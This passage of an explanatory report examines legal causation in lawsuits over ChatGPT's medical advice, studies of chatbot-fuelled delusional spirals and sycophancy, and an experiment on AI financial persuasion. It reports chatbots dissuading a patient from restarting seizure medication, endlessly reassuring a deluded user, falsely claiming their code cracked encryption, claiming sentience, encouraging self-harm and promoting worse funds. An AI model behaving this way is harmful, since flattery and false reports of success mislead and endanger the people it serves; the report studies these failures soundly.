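The outcome of those earlier attempts weakens that argument. The first time, her seizures returned and she went back on the medicine. The second time, she saw another doctor and told him she was afraid of the side effects. Both times she returned to treatment fairly soon. In 2026 she noticed the same kinds of warning, but ChatGPT explained them away. She also raised her concerns 158 times, which someone determined to stop regardless would have had little reason to do.

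Her own past is an imperfect comparison, because she had never before faced losing her job and her right to stay in the country at once. But it suggests that the advice may have affected her decision to continue more than her decision to start.

These decisions have different counterfactuals. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss the drug in January, she might have made her own plan, asked a different chatbot or stopped all at once, which could have been more dangerous than a gradual reduction. If it had told her in early February that she was probably having seizures and needed her neurologist, she seems more likely to have listened, because she was frightened and following its instructions day by day. The question about restarting the drug is the clearest example, since she had proposed the safer course herself and ChatGPT talked her out of it.

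Both causal claims have to hold for the same reply. Let q be the probability that a proper reply would have kept her on the drug or returned her to it, and s the probability that she would then have lived. Assuming that a proper reply could have saved her only in this way:

probability that a proper reply would have saved her = q × s

If s is 87%, the product exceeds one half only when q is above about 58%. A 60% chance that she would have taken the advice gives 52%, and a 50% chance gives 44%. The chat log doesn't contain a value for q or s. The best moment to intervene also isn't obvious. In January q was lower, because she was determined, but s was higher, because she would never have missed a dose. By 11 February q was probably higher and s lower, since a drug takes time to build up again in the blood.

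### But-for cause and substantial factor

A court faces the same uncertainty but has to reach a yes-or-no answer. The basic legal test is but-for causation, which requires the plaintiff to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that this is more likely than not, so any probability above 50% is enough.

California words the question slightly differently. Its juries decide whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court explained that this test ordinarily includes the but-for test, so it is usually no easier to prove, even though it sounds easier.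 Conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is for independent causes that were each enough to produce the harm, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

The but-for test does not require a single cause. Wan's epilepsy, her deadline, her distrust of doctors and ChatGPT's replies could all have been but-for causes of her death. Her wish to reduce the drug would therefore defeat her parents' claim only if she would have gone through with the same withdrawal, and died, without the wrongful replies.

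The word "wrongful" also changes the counterfactual. A court compares what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had met its legal duties, not with a world without ChatGPT. The parents therefore have to say what a proper ChatGPT would have done, and they say it would have refused. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI knew how to build a hard limit and could have applied one to prescription drugs, because its Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for how models should behave, makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority.

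This argument helps show that a safer design was possible, but it does less to show that a refusal would have saved her, for the reasons already given about January. Similarly, if her parents prove that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, they will have shown that OpenAI broke the law, but they will still have to prove that the violation led to her death.

David Rosenthal's suit against OpenAI uses the wording of the but-for test. Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, started using ChatGPT in June 2025 to help him write poetry and was soon asking it about his medicines. Later that year he spent several weeks in hospital for mental health problems, first voluntarily and then involuntarily. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which his lawyers write that he would not have spiralled "but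 for ChatGPT's repeated encouragement and constant praise".

Confounding is a greater problem for him than for Wan's parents. He already had a diagnosis of ADHD and a history of depression and bipolar behaviour, so he might have had a crisis in 2025 anyway. The start of a crisis could even have caused his heavy chatbot use, because people entering a manic episode often sleep little, talk a lot and start new projects, any of which could lead to such use. He was admitted soon after he started using ChatGPT, which fits both explanations.

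Wan's strongest evidence probably concerns a mood stabiliser that his doctor had recently prescribed. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT told him he had every right to stop taking it and offered to help him come off it. Stopping such a drug could plausibly lead to a relapse. But his lawyers also say he had already told ChatGPT that he wasn't going to take the drug, and they acknowledge that ChatGPT urged him at other times to follow his doctor's orders. A jury would have to decide whether a less agreeable reply would have changed his mind.

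The more-likely-than-not standard makes it hard to win compensation for diffuse harm. In a 1995 case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, a federal appeals court applying California law held that plaintiffs relying on statistics must show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. In the invented population whose illness risk rises by a tenth, none of the 2,750 patients could win on statistics alone under this rule, even though the advice causes 250 of their illnesses. California courts have also refused to compensate patients for a lost chance of survival when they would probably have died anyway, as in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). A Californian in Tierney's position whose chance of survival fell from 30% to 5% would probably receive no compensation for that loss.

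### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

OpenAI's defence in an earlier suit suggests how it may respond to Wan's parents. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. His parents found more than 3,000 pages of conversations on his phone. They had expected to find the explanation in his Snapchat messages or search history (Business Today, *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'*, 2025). His father told NBC, "He would be here but for ChatGPT." OpenAI confirmed that the chat logs were authentic but said they lacked the full context of ChatGPT's replies.

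The family's claims in Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* include negligence and strict product liability. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, while strict liability requires proof that the product was defective, however careful its maker was. Both also require proof that the carelessness or defect caused the harm.

In its answer, OpenAI denied causing the death. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which quotes NBC's report, the company said that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", the harm was due, in whole or in part, to Adam's misuse and to unauthorized, unintended and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

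Misuse and comparative fault are separate defences, although the same facts can support both. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product claim completely if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should therefore count as the only cause of the harm. Comparative fault divides responsibility, so if a jury put a family's losses at $5 million and found the person who died 40% at fault, the family would receive $3 million. OpenAI's phrase "in whole or in part" could cover both defences.

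Much of the dispute therefore depends on foreseeability. The defendant need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact course of events. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, reports that the family's complaint in the Raine case alleges OpenAI's own monitoring systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If that is right, it is hard to call the use unforeseeable, since the company's software was detecting it week after week.

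Either side can use the 100 referrals. OpenAI can dispute but-for cause by arguing that Adam had plenty of good advice and that another warning would have made no difference. The family can reply that the referrals show the danger was recognisable, and that a safe product would have stopped the conversation after the first few. OpenAI told reporters in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. A user who ignored a warning that the next reply contradicted might still have heeded a consistent one.

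In negligence cases, California courts have traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation if the person understood the act and could have resisted the impulse. Wan's parents don't face this obstacle, because she was trying to get a job and showed no sign of intending the withdrawal to kill her.

A misuse defence also looks weaker against them. Tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every day, and OpenAI launched a dedicated health service in January 2026, the same month Wan asked about her dose. A question about changing a prescription is ordinary for such users. Comparative fault is the more promising defence. Wan was an educated adult who hid the reduction from her doctors and refused a test that would have exposed it, and her father begged her to listen to them. Her parents can reply that ChatGPT encouraged several of these choices, so part of what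 looks like her fault was an effect of its advice. A jury could accept this and still assign her a share of the fault.

None of these arguments has decided a case yet. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raine suit with 11 others in a coordinated proceeding, ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The judge, Stephen Murphy, also paused the cases until another judge could take them over, and barred further challenges to the pleadings in the meantime. Some of the suits concern delusions rather than suicide. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, filed three more suits that it expected to be added to the proceeding. The Wan suit is also part of this group.

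OpenAI had not yet filed an answer when IBTimes UK reported on the Wan suit. Press coverage up to early November 2026 reports no ruling on causation in the Wan, Raine or Rosenthal suits. The first such ruling may not concern a death as well documented as Wan's, and a settlement would leave the question of causation without a public answer.

### A model retired before its harms surface

Wan used GPT-4o. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Wan is estimated to have died on 12 February and was found on 14 February. By the time her parents read the log, the public could no longer use the model.

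OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called her death heartbreaking and said that it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. He added that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention and at asking for missing context. OpenAI responded similarly to a suit over the fatal overdose of a young man, Sam Nelson. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes a statement that his conversations also took place on a version that "is no longer available".

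Even if newer models are safer, that has no bearing on whether GPT-4o contributed to a death while it was in service. It could help the plaintiffs, because a better model is evidence that a safer design was possible. Wan's parents already make a version of this argument. According to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*, they cite an October 2025 report in which OpenAI found that GPT-5 handled conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance more safely, and they object that the company kept GPT-4o available for months afterwards. Those findings concern different kinds of conversations from Wan's, so they are only indirect evidence about advice on seizure drugs.

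Retiring a model does more harm to evidence of how often it behaves badly than to evidence of what it told one user. Wan's log records what ChatGPT told her, so nobody needs to rerun GPT-4o to find out. But one log can't show whether a thousand other people who asked about stopping a seizure drug would have received similar reassurance. While a model is in service, a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times, vary the wording and count the dangerous replies. The count would help a court judge whether the product was defective or had given a freak answer, and would help everyone else estimate how many similar harms have gone unnoticed.

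The parents suggest that ChatGPT was less likely to refuse to give medical advice because their daughter wrote in Chinese. This claim needs the same kind of test. 新周刊 cites a 2024 study in which researchers put 315 potentially harmful questions to GPT-3.5-turbo in each language and got seven unsafe answers in Chinese (2.22%) and two in English (0.63%). Those numbers are too small to be confident of any difference, and the model is an older one. A larger comparison on GPT-4o would be much more informative, but outsiders can no longer run it in ChatGPT.

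OpenAI sells software developers separate access to its models, and its January announcement left GPT-4o available to them at that point. Testing that version could provide some evidence, but without ChatGPT's instructions, its memory of the user and the thousands of earlier messages, it is a poor copy of what Wan was using. OpenAI is in a much better position to reconstruct what he used, provided that it has kept the model and the settings, and a court could order it to give experts access. Such an order would help people who have already sued, but not a doctor who suspects a chatbot's advice six months after a patient followed it and wants to check.

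The longer a harm takes to surface, the more likely it is that the model will be gone by then. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for about 21 months. If people had used it evenly over that time, and a certain harm always took six months to surface, then 6/21 of the cases, or 29%, would have surfaced after the model was gone. For a model in service for six months or less, all of them would. People in California generally have two years to sue over an injury or a death, so someone could sue well before the deadline and still have waited longer than the model was in ChatGPT.

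## Delusional spirals in users' chat logs

Some of ChatGPT's replies to Bowen Wan were obviously dangerous, such as the one telling her to stay off her seizure drug. A delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user holds it firmly, may contain few replies like that. The harm builds up over hundreds or thousands of answers in one person's log, and most of them would look harmless if read on their own.

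### Allan Brooks's three weeks

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. Over the next 21 days he spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could bring down the internet and power a levitation machine. Brooks later gave The New York Times his entire chat history, which contained 90,000 words from him and more than a million from ChatGPT. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the resulting article.

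The conversation moved from pi to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the point where the replies went from accurate to flattering.

On the first day, Brooks told ChatGPT that he hadn't finished high school and asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed famous people without degrees. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

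Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack the encryption that protects online payments, and claimed success even though they made little progress. A real success would have endangered computer security worldwide, so Brooks sent security professionals and government agencies warnings that ChatGPT had drafted. Only one person replied. ChatGPT told him that the silence showed how serious his findings were, and later that a security agency was probably watching him. By then he was skipping meals, sleeping little and using more cannabis than usual.

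A second chatbot ended the spiral. Brooks described the whole theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and Gemini put the chance of it being true close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument.

Gemini's answer probably had more to do with starting a new conversation than with Gemini being a better model. For the article in DT Next, the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation and asked for the next reply. Both models endorsed his supposed breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had. An investigator who described the theory to a chatbot in a new conversation might therefore have concluded that chatbots handle such claims well.

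Reading samples of the log would also have been a poor way to find the problem. The reality checks made up roughly 1% of more than 5,000 exchanges, so a reviewer who picked 20 exchanges at random would have had less than a one-in-five chance of seeing one. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who read parts of the log, told the Times, "It's never that disturbing, the transcript itself", but added that the psychological harm was clear.

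The case became public because Brooks recognised the harm, blamed ChatGPT and kept telling people. OpenAI's customer support first sent him formulaic replies, then one that acknowledged a critical failure of its safeguards. He posted about the experience on Reddit, where the reporters found him. An incident record, the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), was compiled from press coverage only after the article appeared in August, more than two months after the spiral ended. According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

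### Nineteen people's logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such conversations. It covers 19 people's chat logs, provided by users who reported psychological harm from chatbots or by those users' families. Some participants answered a public call, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

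The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. They gave it each message along with the three before it, and it scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the codes concerning harm and a few others required at least 9.

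To validate these labels, the team took 20 messages for each code, 10 that Gemini had flagged and 10 chosen at random. Three researchers labelled each of the 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answer. Gemini agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the researchers.

Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms. Of the 299 messages it flagged, the human majority confirmed 183 (61%). Among the 280 random messages, it flagged 49 and the humans 25. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, but some codes held up much better than others:

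| What the message contains | Share of messages | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
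| User expresses delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The first five rows show shares of chatbot messages, and the last row shows the share of user messages. Each figure is an average across the 19 participants, which matters because two people account for almost half of all the messages. Averaged this way, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of messages, but the figure is over a fifth if all the logs are pooled.

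The main finding is that more than 80% of chatbot messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy, although the figure in the accompanying chart's caption is more than 70%. Either figure is hard to interpret because the markers include encouraging the user and restating what they said, which chatbots also do in ordinary conversations about recipes or spreadsheets. Judging whether 80% is unusual would require logs from people who came to no harm.

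The claims of sentience are more informative because they are easier to label reliably and there is little reason for a chatbot to make them in one message out of five. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

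Two researchers checked all of the most serious messages that Gemini had flagged. They confirmed 69 in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, and 82 that expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. These replies are the most likely to appear in an incident report, but they are a tiny fraction of the logs.

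### Longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. The researchers consider it possible that such messages keep people talking, but they acknowledge that people who are already absorbed in a conversation could instead be drawing these messages out of the chatbot.

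The comparison controls for a message's relative position in the conversation, so a third explanation is that claims of sentience may occur mostly in long conversations without prolonging them. Suppose that a chatbot only claims to be sentient after 200 messages, and that the claim has no effect on anyone. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, which is long enough to contain the claim, 500 messages remain. Only seven remain halfway through a conversation of 14 messages, the median in these logs, which is too short to contain it. The claims would therefore seem to prolong conversations even though they had no effect. Comparing messages at the same absolute position, such as the 200th, would be more informative.

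The larger limitation is that every participant had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study can therefore show what spirals look like but not how common they are, or how often the same chatbot behaviour leads to little or no harm. It also has no diagnoses or clinical outcomes, though journalists had corroborated the events in some of the logs.

### How agreement can mislead a rational user

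*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that only someone gullible or ill could fall into a spiral. The study simulated a user who is neither. She weighs evidence by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief, and has no stake in the answer.

In their example she is unsure whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts with a prior belief of 50% that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

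1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two relevant facts, such as the day's news stories. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
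3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim most supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

An alarming fact is more likely in a world where vaccines are dangerous, by a ratio of 3/5 to 2/5. When the chatbot reports one, she revises her odds that they are dangerous:

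new odds = old odds × (3/5) / (2/5) = old odds × 1.5

One alarming reply raises her confidence that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 60%, a second raises it to 69% and a third to 77%. A reassuring reply divides the odds by 1.5, which cancels out one alarming reply. To become 99% sure, she has to receive 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones.

With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens. Only 40% of replies are alarming, and the chance that they ever get 12 ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a sycophantic chatbot, the chance of an alarming reply depends on what she says, which depends on what the earlier replies led her to believe. The table shows how likely the next reply is to be alarming for three chatbots, two of which are sycophantic in every reply:

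| Lead of alarming replies so far | Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Impartial | Sycophantic, can invent facts | Sycophantic, true facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 77% | 53% |
| 5 | 88% | 40% | 88% | 58% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 99% | 64% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Even when a tenth of replies were sycophantic, simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became that sure. A chatbot that invented facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled fewer users at every level, so within the model sycophancy does more harm than inaccuracy alone.

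The model also shows why looking for the one reply that caused a false belief can be futile. If she ends up 12 alarming replies ahead, deleting any one of them and leaving the others unchanged lowers her confidence only from 99.2% to 98.9%. No single reply passes a but-for test, although together they account for the whole change.

### True statements and informed users

The last column of the table describes a chatbot that never says anything false. It can still choose between its two facts. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can agree truthfully unless both facts are reassuring, so she hears something alarming with probability 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. When she says they are safe, she hears something alarming only if both facts are, with probability (2/5)², or 16%. If p is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous:

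chance of an alarming reply = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

This passes 50% once p exceeds about 71%. Three alarming replies at the start are enough to push p above that level, and from then on the true facts she hears tend to move her further from the truth. Most users never reach that level, because reassuring facts are more common. But if the conversation could go on indefinitely, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood. She is misled because she treats the facts as a fair sample when the chatbot has chosen them to please her.

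Telling her about sycophancy reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it is being sycophantic. She estimates this during the conversation from how often it agrees with her. She went badly wrong far less often than the naive user. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels the flattery was so obvious that she learned to ignore it. The truthful sycophant was harder for her to detect than the inventive one because it agreed with her less often. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot agrees 40% of the time, a truthful sycophant 64% of the time and an inventive one always.

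The paper's title overstates the danger to an informed user. A user who reasons correctly, starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. This follows from a general limit on how often evidence can mislead someone who interprets it correctly. The dramatic results come from the naive user, who reasons correctly from a mistaken view of how the chatbot behaves. A small extra risk could still harm many people if hundreds of millions use the chatbot.

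Real users who know about sycophancy may also apply that knowledge less well than she does. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but carried on.

Some of the model's other assumptions matter more. The user's only source of information is the chatbot, whereas Brooks escaped his delusion by consulting a second chatbot. She also starts out 50% sure of the falsehood, which is far too high for a belief like his. If she started at 1 in 1,000, misleading replies would have to outnumber the others by 29 to make her 99% sure, and she would hardly ever voice the belief, so the chatbot would have little chance to agree with it. The model is therefore better at explaining how a suspicion grows than how an outlandish belief begins. ChatGPT did much to start Brooks's belief by praising a vague remark and then proposing applications for it.

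No human took part in the simulations. They show that sycophancy could produce spirals in people with nothing wrong with them, but they don't show that it produced the spirals in Moore's logs.

### Illness first, or the chatbot?

A rival explanation is that many of these people were already becoming ill, and the illness caused both the heavy chatbot use and the delusion. The same kind of confounding complicates David Rosenthal's suit.

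Delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* cites people who believed that radios were listening to them or that satellites were spying on them, but nobody thinks the radios caused their illness. Hamilton Morrin, a psychosis researcher interviewed in the article, thinks chatbots differ because they answer back and reinforce the belief. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots are the cause.

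Experts disagreed even about Brooks, who had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his log, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. The therapist he began seeing in July, after the belief had collapsed, told the Times that he didn't think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

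Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't yield to contrary evidence. Brooks gave up his belief soon after he heard a credible contrary opinion, which supports the therapist's view. He had asked the chatbot for such an opinion more than 50 times, but the chatbot had helped create the belief. Manic episodes can also end on their own within weeks, however, so the timing could be a coincidence.

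In the larger study, at least 15 of the 19 logs contained five or more messages that Gemini flagged as mentioning the user's own mental health diagnosis. Sixteen contained five or more about feeling isolated. This may be only weak support for the rival explanation, because the diagnoses include self-diagnoses and conditions such as ADHD, and many people who use chatbots heavily without harm might mention the same things.

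*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), by Mehta, Moore and colleagues, uses the order of messages in these logs to study who influenced whom. A statistical model in which user and chatbot each affect the other's later messages fitted far better than one that left out the chatbot's effect on the user. This is evidence that the chatbots did more than echo what users already believed. It doesn't rule out a worsening illness that made users' messages more delusional over the same period. Also, with nearly 400,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant.

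Both explanations could be right about the same person. Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendency to agree interacts with the biases of vulnerable users. Someone who would have had a mild episode anyway might have a severe one, or have it a year earlier. The harm is then the difference between that episode and a milder or later one, which is harder to estimate than the difference between illness and good health.

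Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two:

- **Dates from outside the chat.** If illness came first, lost sleep, strange texts to friends or unusual spending should begin before chatbot use rises. Phone data and relatives' accounts could show this, as could psychiatric records for those who had them.
- **Comparison logs.** Researchers could collect the earlier chats of people who have just had a first psychotic episode, and those of people of the same age and medical history who used chatbots as much but stayed well. If sycophantic replies were equally common in both groups, the case against the chatbot would be weaker.
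- **Changes to the chatbot that have nothing to do with the user's health.** When a company makes a model more flattering for everyone on a given day, the number of people who are already falling ill doesn't change. If new delusions become more common among its users soon afterwards, and less common after the company reverses the change, illness alone is a poor explanation.

The last would probably be the most convincing, since it comes closest to an experiment. Because psychosis is rare, this approach would need data on a very large number of users, which only the companies currently have.

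### Tests of newer models

Researchers can test how models respond to a simulated user or to messages from a real user's delusional spiral, but they can't ethically put people through spirals to see which chatbots cause them.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), from the City University of New York and King's College London, gave five models the same simulated conversation with a user whose delusions escalate over 116 turns. They varied how much of the earlier conversation each model saw, using three different amounts, and had human raters assess the replies. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok, Gemini and the older GPT-4o gave riskier replies than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok told the simulated user that "slipping is the point". The gap between models shows that such replies are avoidable,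 but a single invented conversation is a weak basis for ranking the models.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used a wider range of models and a slower build-up. In late 2025 its researchers sent 30 messages, one a day, to each of 15 models. The messages were written as if from a man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who moved from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day instead of answering. The script was fixed, so the man's next message was the same whether a model had urged him to see a doctor or agreed that someone was watching him. This makes the models easy to compare, but it can't show how a model's replies would affect what a real user says next.

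Other studies let the simulated user react to the chatbot. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), GPT-5 imitates real Reddit users, and the researchers score each of its turns for delusional language. A rising score could reflect the chatbot's influence, or just how GPT-5 portrays such users as a conversation continues. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), by Aquilina and colleagues, pairs each delusional simulated user with a similar one who isn't delusional. This provides a comparison group, which the real logs lack, but the users in it are also simulated.

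In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation, of up to 20 messages each, from 18 people who had reported harm. They chose stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly. At each message from the user, they had a newer model reply in place of the original chatbot, and another model, GPT-5.1, judged the reply.

That choice makes the headline improvement misleading. The original replies contained delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4's replies. But when the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, its rate was only 50.3%. A model's worst replies will usually look better on a second attempt, even if the model hasn't changed. The fairer comparison is between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement.

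Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo had a lower rate (32.3%) than the newer GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1%, and a version of Grok 4.20 reached about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher rate of the romantic or companionable remarks that Moore and colleagues classed as concerning (27.0%) than the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering made no clear difference. Companies have released newer models since, so these figures are somewhat out of date.

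Longer chat histories made several behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after controlling for the content of earlier replies. A safety test that uses only short conversations would miss this effect. For comparison, Brooks's conversation ran to more than 5,000 exchanges.

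The replays may still understate the problem. GPT-4o may have done better on the second attempt partly because of what the test left out, including ChatGPT's own instructions and its memory of other conversations. Toner thinks this memory, which is on by default, may make spirals worse, because a user who opens a new chat to get a fresh opinion doesn't really get one.

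## Financial and legal advice whose cost appears later

Financial advice can do lasting harm in a single sentence, whereas a delusional spiral builds up over hundreds or thousands of messages. The person who follows the advice may never find out that it harmed them.

Suppose a woman of 35 asks a chatbot where to invest £10,000 until she retires. It recommends an index fund, which holds the shares that make up a stock-market index, with a fee of 1.2% a year. Another fund tracks the same index for 0.2%. If the index returns 6% a year and the fee comes off that return, then after 30 years she would have:

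cheaper fund: £10,000 × 1.058³⁰ ≈ £54,300

dearer fund: £10,000 × 1.048³⁰ ≈ £40,800

The more expensive fund costs her about £13,500, a quarter of what she could have had. The loss grows gradually, from £100 after one year to about £1,600 after ten, with no single event to mark it. Her statements may list the fee, but they don't show how much she would have had in the cheaper fund.

She won't see the problem in her returns either. Share returns often differ from their long-run average by 15 percentage points in a year, which is 15 times the difference in fees. Over n years, chance typically moves her average annual return by about 15/√n points. A one-point shortfall stands out clearly only when that figure falls to about half a point, which takes 900 years.

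She could compare the two funds in a few minutes. They hold the same shares, so the gap between them comes almost entirely from the fees, and anyone can calculate what £10,000 would have become in the cheaper one. It is much harder to work out what would have happened to Warren Tierney or Bowen Wan. But whether she would have chosen the cheaper fund without the chatbot is as uncertain as in their cases, and she has no reason to ask.

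### An experiment with two index funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured how readily people follow such a recommendation. The economists, from the University of Bayreuth in Germany, ran their experiment online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played advisers or banks.

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, which the researchers later converted into pounds. The investor first decided how much to pay into an index fund every period, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. For someone paying in x units per period, the final value was proportional to:

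provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91

provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97

A is better if x is below about 66.7 and B is better above that, whatever the index does. Economists call the worse option dominated because it pays less in every possible outcome, so nobody has a reason to prefer it, however they feel about risk. An investor who paid in all 100 units ended up with only about 2% less from A than from B.

A group of 300 investors chose without advice, and 64% of them picked the better fund. The other investors first exchanged messages with an adviser who was promoting one of the two funds, which the researchers had selected at random:

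| Adviser | Investors | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 600 | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 600 | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, on commission | 600 | 80% | 49% |
| Self-described professional adviser, on commission | 200 | 82% | 38% |

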